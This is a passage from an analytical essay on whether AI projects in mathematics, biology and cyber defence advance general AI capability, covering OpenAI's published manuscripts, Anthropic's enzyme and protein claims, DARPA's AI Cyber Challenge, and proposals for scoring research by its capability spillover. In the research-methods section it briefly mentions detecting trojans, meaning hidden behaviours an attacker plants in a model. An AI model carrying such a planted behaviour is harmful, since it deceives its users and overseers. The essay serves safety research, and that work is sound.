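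This makes a spillover plausible, but none of these statements measures one. In an experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small model's scores in programming and science. Training on biology might do the same, or it might mostly add specialised knowledge.

Science programmes also give companies new users. OpenAI offers 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Free users bring in no money at first, but a company can learn from their questions where its models fail.

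### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and OpenAI says they include solutions to hundreds of open problems. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

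The manuscripts mostly displayed a capability that the model already had, and OpenAI would have had the same model if it had never set the 4,000 problems. OpenAI says it expanded its tests on open problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, whereas OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, used a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

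OpenAI's earlier results in mathematics fit this pattern. In February 2026 the company attempted First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the attempt a one-week "side-sprint" that consisted mostly of querying a model then in training, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In May, OpenAI disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős while evaluating another unreleased model.

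But over the longer term, mathematics has helped build AI capability as well as display it. Five years ago an OpenAI system scored 55% on a test of simple arithmetic problems, a little below a group of children aged nine to 12. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts that companies then used mathematics to train their models, partly because answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from its mistakes. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested in mathematics because they see its precision as part of the key to general intelligence.

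According to Avigad, general capability was the aim and mathematics was a means to it. On that account, the gain was intended rather than a spillover from beneficial science. The development of the 2025 Olympiad model also suggests that mathematics is closely linked to other work inside OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the reinforcement learning system behind that model also helped train the general assistant ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest.

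The new collection could still help OpenAI build its next model. Like FrontierMath, it could serve as a test for experimental models, and OpenAI could use the problems with computer-checkable proofs in reinforcement learning. The manuscripts contain no evidence about these effects, which would come from how OpenAI uses the problems after publication.

Outsiders have checked only part of the work. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, which left 719. About 42% of the main results have been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A Lean check can show that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had found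 solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but the panel has not endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. A correct proof remains correct however OpenAI obtained it, but it is much weaker evidence of the model's capability if people helped to produce it or if it took many failed attempts.

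### Anthropic's enzyme claim

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent found short repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

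Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Anthropic published the results as a preprint, before peer review. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating, though Anthropic released his remarks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford University team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes how independent Claude's discovery was. Mestre, a researcher in the group, said his team had studied the enzymes for four years and shared its findings with Claude, and that Anthropic's result matched the team's work. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

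The implications for spillovers depend on which account is right. If Anthropic is right, the agents found the pattern in the DNA data, and the episode shows what a general model can do with a large database and a lot of computing. If the Copenhagen team's work reached the model through its conversations, the discovery shows less capability, and scientists would be unintentionally supplying a company with valuable unpublished data. Similar results alone can't establish which account is right, because two groups studying the same natural system may notice the same thing.

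The enzyme project may have advanced Claude's capability as well as displayed it. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says it formed the team in the spring to see whether general AI models could speed up such discoveries. The team's work ranges from training Claude in biology to running experiments. That training may have improved the model before the search began, but Anthropic gives no comparison with a version of Claude that lacked it.

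Another Anthropic project had a better external check. The company asked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to design small proteins that attach to 15 targets. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked, with success rates ranging from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Anthropic gives 10–15% as the typical success rate in the field. The tests support the claim that the designs worked, but they do not show whether Anthropic's interest in biology had made the models better at anything else.

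### Cyber defence

The AI Cyber Challenge shows how a defensive project can use general models without advancing them much. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that automatically find and repair flaws in open-source software. By DARPA's count, the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

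Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest. The teams relied heavily on existing language models, combined with conventional software-testing tools, and the finalists' main contribution was the software they built around the models. Better software of this kind can make a model more useful for a task, but most of the finalists' software is specific to finding and fixing flaws.

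The contest could have a larger effect through its test problems. Each one pairs a program with a known flaw and an automatic way to check a repair, so it would suit reinforcement learning. Training on many such problems might make a model better at programming in general. We can't tell from the contest's results whether this has happened, because DARPA measured flaws and repairs rather than changes in the underlying models.

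In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its cyber skills, and gave selected companies and software maintainers access so they could repair their systems first. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for these skills and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. By this account, the defensive purpose shaped how the model was released but did not produce its cyber skills. The model's success at designing proteins is consistent with broad improvement, but doesn't rule out special training in protein design or cybersecurity.

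OpenAI has described a more deliberate approach, calling GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Such training could also raise general coding ability. OpenAI later restricted the strongest cyber capabilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers, but the statement about GPT-5.3-Codex does not establish how Astra acquired them.

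Developers also have reasons to favour one account of where these skills came from. One company may prefer to say that a dangerous skill emerged unintentionally, while another may want security customers to know that it trained its model for their needs. Outsiders would need the training records to tell which account is correct.

Restricting access to a model protects against misuse and gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, but it does not undo the general progress that produced the model. Even when a company has good defensive reasons for offering limited access, any revenue and experience it gains can help it build the next model.

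### The cases by route

The table lists reported effects on AI development separately from scientific or defensive results. The last column lists checks of the reported result, because outsiders have not measured a spillover into general capability in any of these cases.

| Case | Route | Reported effect or result | Who reports it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Methods of a specialised model | Protein prediction; no measured effect on general models | Google DeepMind | Yes, of the predictions |
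| AlphaEvolve, Gemini | Discovery that speeds AI development | Training time down 1% | Google DeepMind | No |
| AlphaEvolve, data centres | Discovery that frees computing | 0.7% of Google's computing recovered | Google Cloud | No |
| AlphaEvolve, Klarna | Discovery that speeds AI development | Training speed of one model doubled | Google DeepMind | No |
| Genesis Mission | Money, data and computing | Over $5 billion from agencies and $2.4 billion from companies; no measured effect on general models | FedScoop and Wilkinson | Does not apply to pledges |
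| OpenAI's manuscripts | General model applied to mathematics | 372 families of results | OpenAI | Partial; about 42% of main results in Lean |
| Enzyme system | General model applied to biology | One system of unknown function | Anthropic | Not peer reviewed; origin disputed |
| Protein designs | General model applied to biology | Over 20% of designs worked | Anthropic | Outside firms made and tested them |
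| AI Cyber Challenge | General models applied to defence | 54 planted flaws found, 43 repaired | DARPA | Organisers scored the teams |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General model released to defenders | Cyber skill from general improvements | Anthropic | Not of the skill's origin |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model with restricted cyber access | Strongest cyber capabilities limited to testers | OpenAI | Not of the skill's origin |

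## Proposals to score work by how much it advances capability

Nobody has measured how much AlphaFold, the AI Cyber Challenge or the Genesis Mission advanced general capability. Several writers want estimates of work's effect on general capability to become routine, so that researchers and funders can consider it when they choose or publish work. Their proposals apply to research methods, benchmarks, grant applications and uses of AI.

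*Project Proposal*, a forum post calling for practical guidelines, argues against relying on each researcher's instinct to judge whether their work is harmful. People may believe their own work is harmless because they want to continue it, or because none of their colleagues seem worried. The post suggests that up to four people study the question, possibly for as long as two years.

### Research methods

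Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both a new safety method's effect on a safety metric, such as how well a model detects anomalies, and whether the method "can be used" to increase general capability. Researchers would judge the second by results that tend to rise with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. Because of the phrase "can be used", testing only the finished safety model would not be enough. A team that builds a lie detector, for example, would also have to check whether the same technique helps a model use knowledge that it normally leaves out of its answers.

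In their anomaly detection example, more accurate image models were generally better detectors. A method that only makes a model more accurate raises its detection score along this trend, but leaves the model no safer than expected for its accuracy. A method makes differential progress if it raises the detection score above the trend.

In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks (2023) described how a team could train a model on ten times as much data, see its anomaly detection score go up and publish a safety paper. He wanted safety researchers to look instead for desirable properties that larger models won't acquire anyway. One of his examples was better detection of trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model), because it does not make the model better at programming.

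Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet for effects that a test can't capture. It has 15 questions that authors answer about their own paper, including six on the balance between safety and capability.

| Question | What the authors answer | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | How the work improves safety more than general capability | Written |
| 10 | One way it could speed up general capability or bring catastrophic risks sooner | Written |
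| 11 | Whether it advances tasks that capability researchers usually study | Tick box |
| 12 | Whether it helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness | Tick box |
| 13 | Whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Tick box |
| 14 | Whether it improves safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities | Tick box |

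A tick counts against the work, but Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive, and they do not add the ticks into a score.

They filled in sheets for five papers, including some of their own. One of these, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, introduced 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. Under question 10, the sheet records this as a contribution to capability research. Efficiency is also one of the goals listed in question 12, but its box was left empty on the grounds that the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speedups.

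Their reasoning is plausible, but it mixes whether the work improved efficiency, which a reader can check, with how much that mattered, which depends on what others would have done. They could have kept the two separate by ticking the box and then giving their explanation.

A forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote applies the same approach to a whole field, assessing how much progress in each research area would help general capability. Teaching models to avoid gaining unnecessary power would probably reduce capability, since it restricts their options. Work on moral decisions would add little to general capability if researchers model lasting values such as wellbeing, but a lot if they model which summaries or films people like. Building AI systems that do moral philosophy could also advance general capability if researchers made them better at research in general. These assessments are verbal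 judgements. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, later called such judgements an unreliable guide to how safety benchmarks relate to capability.

### The safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe their aim as improving "a safety-capabilities ratio". They use the phrase loosely and give no formula, but calculating a score requires one. The ratio could be a model's safety score divided by its capability score, or the gain in safety divided by the gain in capability. The table shows both versions for the invented models from the start of this subject, where every two points of capability normally bring one point of safety, and for a new model halfway between B and C.

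| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety ÷ capability | Gain in safety ÷ gain in capability | Safety gain beyond the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | – | – |
| B | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | Undefined | 10 |
| Halfway | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |

Neither ratio works well. Dividing the scores makes C look worse than A, although C is exactly as safe as its capability predicts. Dividing the gains is impossible for B, the model Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer, because B's capability gain is zero.

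A ratio of gains also ignores how large the gains are. A project that adds 10 points of safety and 1 of capability scores 10, while one that adds 1 point of safety and 0.05 of capability scores 20, despite adding a tenth as much safety.

The ratio of safety gain to capability gain can also rank a harmful method above a helpful one when capability falls. A method that raises safety by 10 points and lowers capability by 5 scores −2, while one that lowers safety by 10 points and capability by 5 scores +2. The ratio is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If safety rises by 5 points and capability by 0.1, the ratio is 50. But if the true change in capability could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.6, the ratio could be about 8, enormous, or negative.

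The ratio is useful when a funder limits the total capability gain and can repeat a project. If the limit is one extra point of capability and the small project can be repeated twenty times, the funder gets 20 points of safety instead of 10. Research projects rarely work like this, since repeating an experiment doesn't repeat its benefit.

The last column of the table uses a difference instead:

safety gain beyond the default = Δs − k × Δc

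Here Δs and Δc are the changes in safety and capability, and k is the safety that one point of capability normally brings, here 0.5. The two projects now score 9.5 and 0.975, which puts the larger one first. Someone who thinks extra capability is harmful can replace k with a larger weight. The larger project stays ahead until the weight reaches about 9.5, meaning that one extra point of capability cancels about 9.5 points of safety.

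The difference can handle zero and negative changes, but it depends on k, which researchers have to estimate from other models and which may change as those models improve. It can also give the same score to a project with no spillover and to one with a large spillover and an even larger safety gain, so authors would still need to report both changes.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from general capability scaling. This is evidence of differential progress, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning also changed the agents' general capability.

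### Benchmarks

Ren and colleagues apply a score earlier, to the tests researchers use. They ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report each benchmark's capabilities correlation.

Readers can use the correlation to judge how suspicious to be of an improved score. If a laboratory announces a better result on a benchmark with a correlation of 80%, the first explanation to consider is that the model simply became more capable. With a correlation of 10%, this explanation is less likely, but the laboratory's method may still have raised capability.

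The correlation also depends on how a benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, in which models label records of agents' actions, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another. A benchmark's creator who wanted a low figure could report the second. Creators have a reason to want a low figure, because Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability, and people could use the reported correlation to decide whether a project counts as safety research at all.

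### A funding rule

A funder can refuse to pay for capability work presented as safety. The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It excluded proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance metrics unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post announcing the call, said that the agreement had taken a year to negotiate.

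One forum user read the clause as excluding all research with high capability externalities. Another replied that it excludes only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent on standard measures. That reading might still allow work that improves a model's situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and what is happening around it), or tools for understanding models, even if those tools turn out to be more useful for capability than for safety.

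The narrower reading fits the text better. In the three-model picture, the clause rules out model C, whose safety rose only because its capability did. Whether it rules out the halfway model is debatable, since half of that model's safety gain came from capability and the clause uses the word "primarily". The clause allows a method that produces model B, even if the method later helps somebody else build a stronger system. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment led to ChatGPT, but a proposal for it could probably have passed this clause, because its human-feedback training lowered several standard test scores.

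In the same call, NSF also invited methods for improving performance by directly adapting a system's internal logic, which could easily raise general capability. Applicants had to include four special sections, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, but none of these required them to estimate their project's effect on general capability.

In its first year the programme gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to the GRASP Laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, whose researchers won two of the grants. NSF's examples include a Harvard project on mathematical assurances that AI systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. To tell whether the clause changed any decisions, someone would need to compare the winning proposals with the rejected ones and find out which researchers saw the clause and did not apply.

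### Applications

Scoring a use of AI is harder, because the same application can use an existing model or require a new one. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up applications that help people anticipate problems, coordinate or reduce particular risks. Their examples include forecasting tools, automated negotiation, better information security and automated safety research. They argue that even a small speedup could matter if it brings a protective capability into use before the dangerous capability it guards against.

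Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers whether work on such tools would also speed up AI in general. Some applications, such as negotiation tools, are peripheral to AI progress. They might speed it up by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and the net effect is likely to be very small. Other applications could have a real effect, for example because automating research in one field helps to automate it in another. For these, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against the benefit of the extra preparation time the world would have without it.

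This approach sorts applications but does not score them. Forethought lists automated safety research among the most promising applications, but it also seems to be among the most likely to advance capability, since agents that can do post-training for safety can also do it for capability. Forethought accepts that the benefit can outweigh the downside, but it does not estimate either one for this application.

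How much a project advances general capability depends on the kind of support as well as the application. Forethought suggests funding datasets, ways to grade performance, software around models, and better user interfaces. An interface that helps diplomats use a negotiation tool adds almost nothing to the underlying model, but a dataset of well-documented research, with notes and failed attempts, could help train any company's research agent.

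The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a different test in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. The test counts how many of three properties a system has at a high level: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Properties | Aguirre's examples | His recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| One | A bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality), AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (intelligence) | The least problematic; build them |
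| Two | A smart, general system that only answers questions | Useful but riskier; manage with great effort |
| Three | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence | Do not build until someone can guarantee safety |

Aguirre wants this test to affect the law. Keep The Future Human proposes strict liability for developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, along with hard limits on computing power.

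The test measures how dangerous a system could be, not how much it helps someone build a stronger one. A narrow program that designs better AI chips has only one of the properties, yet it could speed up every frontier model. A company can also change how many of the properties a system has without changing its model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines a five-level scale, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. If a company makes its agent ask for approval before each step, the agent becomes less autonomous, but its model is just as useful to the company's AI researchers.

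A capability score could borrow a method from *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which proposes measuring how much a frontier model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. This method includes a counterfactual comparison, which Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements lack. A similar measure of spillovers would compare how fast a team improves a general model with and without a given tool.

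*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria. Each of its 780 scores comes with quotations from the policy, the reasons for the score and suggestions for improvement. The scores cover what companies promise, not how their products affect frontier capability, but if capability scores were published in the same format, outsiders could dispute them point by point.

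### A worked example

The following scores are invented to show how an application might be scored, and none of these writers proposed them. Size (y in the net-gain formula) is the number of days by which the application would bring frontier capability forward if nobody else did the same work. Share (q) is the fraction of that effect that others would not have produced. Multiplying the two gives the counterfactual effect.

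| Application | Main route | Size (days) | Share | Counterfactual effect (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Methods and data that developers reuse in general models | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Vulnerability finder | Programming problems with automatic checks, used in training | 1–10 | 0.2 | 0.2–2 |
| General research agent | Direct use in AI research | 10–100 | 0.1 | 1–10 |

For comparison, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is equivalent to less than three days of progress if computing power for training quadruples every year.

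The shares follow from a point Forethought makes about benefits. Companies quickly build the most obviously profitable applications, so an extra project may bring one forward by only weeks or months, while a neglected application could arrive years sooner. The same reasoning applies to side effects. Many companies want a general research agent, so most of its effect on capability would probably happen even without any one project.

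The protein model clearly scores lowest, but the other two ranges overlap between one and two days, and their order depends heavily on the share. If the agent's developers argued that their share was 0.02 instead of 0.1, its score would fall to 0.2–2 days, the same as the vulnerability finder's, and their claim would be hard to disprove.

The vulnerability finder's score depends on how its developers build it. The score could be close to zero if they only write software around an existing model, as most teams in the AI Cyber Challenge did, but near the top of the range if they train a new model on thousands of repair problems. A funder therefore can't get a reliable score by looking up "cyber defence" in a table.

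A number of days may be the wrong way to score the research agent. An agent that permanently speeds up AI research has an effect that grows over time, so its score depends on how far ahead the scorer looks. The three scores also leave out benefits. The agent might speed up safety research more than capability, in which case the best project would have the highest score in the table.

Aguirre's test would probably rank the three in the same order, counting one property for the protein model, perhaps two for the vulnerability finder and up to three for the agent. Applications this different are easy to rank, so the agreement is little help in predicting how either method would rank more similar ones.

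### Objections and replies

Researchers could game any of these scores by choosing capability tests that their method barely affects, or by understating their own share of the effect. Even without gaming, an average can be misleading. A single test accounted for the whole apparent gain of Thomson Reuters' values-trained model. A funder could reduce these problems by naming the capability tests before the work begins and having someone else run them. Outside testers could measure the change in test scores, but they would have no better way than the researchers to find out what competitors were about to do.

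Another objection is that the largest effects may be indirect. The work on induction heads explained how language models copy earlier text. It offered no safety method to which Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements could be applied, but it helped inspire the H3 design. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, had a similar worry about forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow. Such forecasts could warn society of dangers, but the respondent feared they would also enable advances in dual-use capabilities (those with both harmful and harmless uses).

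Question 10 of the X-Risk Sheet is a partial reply, because it requires authors to name at least one way their work could speed up capability. On the sheet for an anomaly detection method, the authors named active learning, in which a model picks the examples it would learn most from. They judged this route unimportant because the two fields had shared few ideas. Other researchers can check years later whether a written prediction like this was right, although the prediction does not measure the effect.

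Scores could also discourage useful work. Question 12 lists helpfulness, reasoning and following clear instructions as general goals, so an author would have to tick the box for most attempts to make language models more reliable. Yet question 8 penalizes methods that reduce capability or economic value, because companies under competitive pressure may not adopt them. Adversarial training, which makes image models resist attacks, gets a tick there because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Authors can therefore most easily avoid both ticks by studying problems whose solutions would hardly raise or lower capability, which excludes many important ones.

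Hendrycks and Mazeika can answer that a tick is only a prompt for discussion, and that the conclusion of the sheet on adversarial training is still that the method improves the balance between safety and capability. This works as long as readers look at the explanations, but a funder with hundreds of applications may just count the ticks.

Forethought's more general reply is to weigh the downside of faster AI progress against a project's benefits instead of rejecting every project that contributes to it. It adds that the balance may shift over time, because giving up a beneficial application does more harm as AI takes over a larger share of important work. A project's 2025 score could therefore be out of date a few years later even if the project had not changed.
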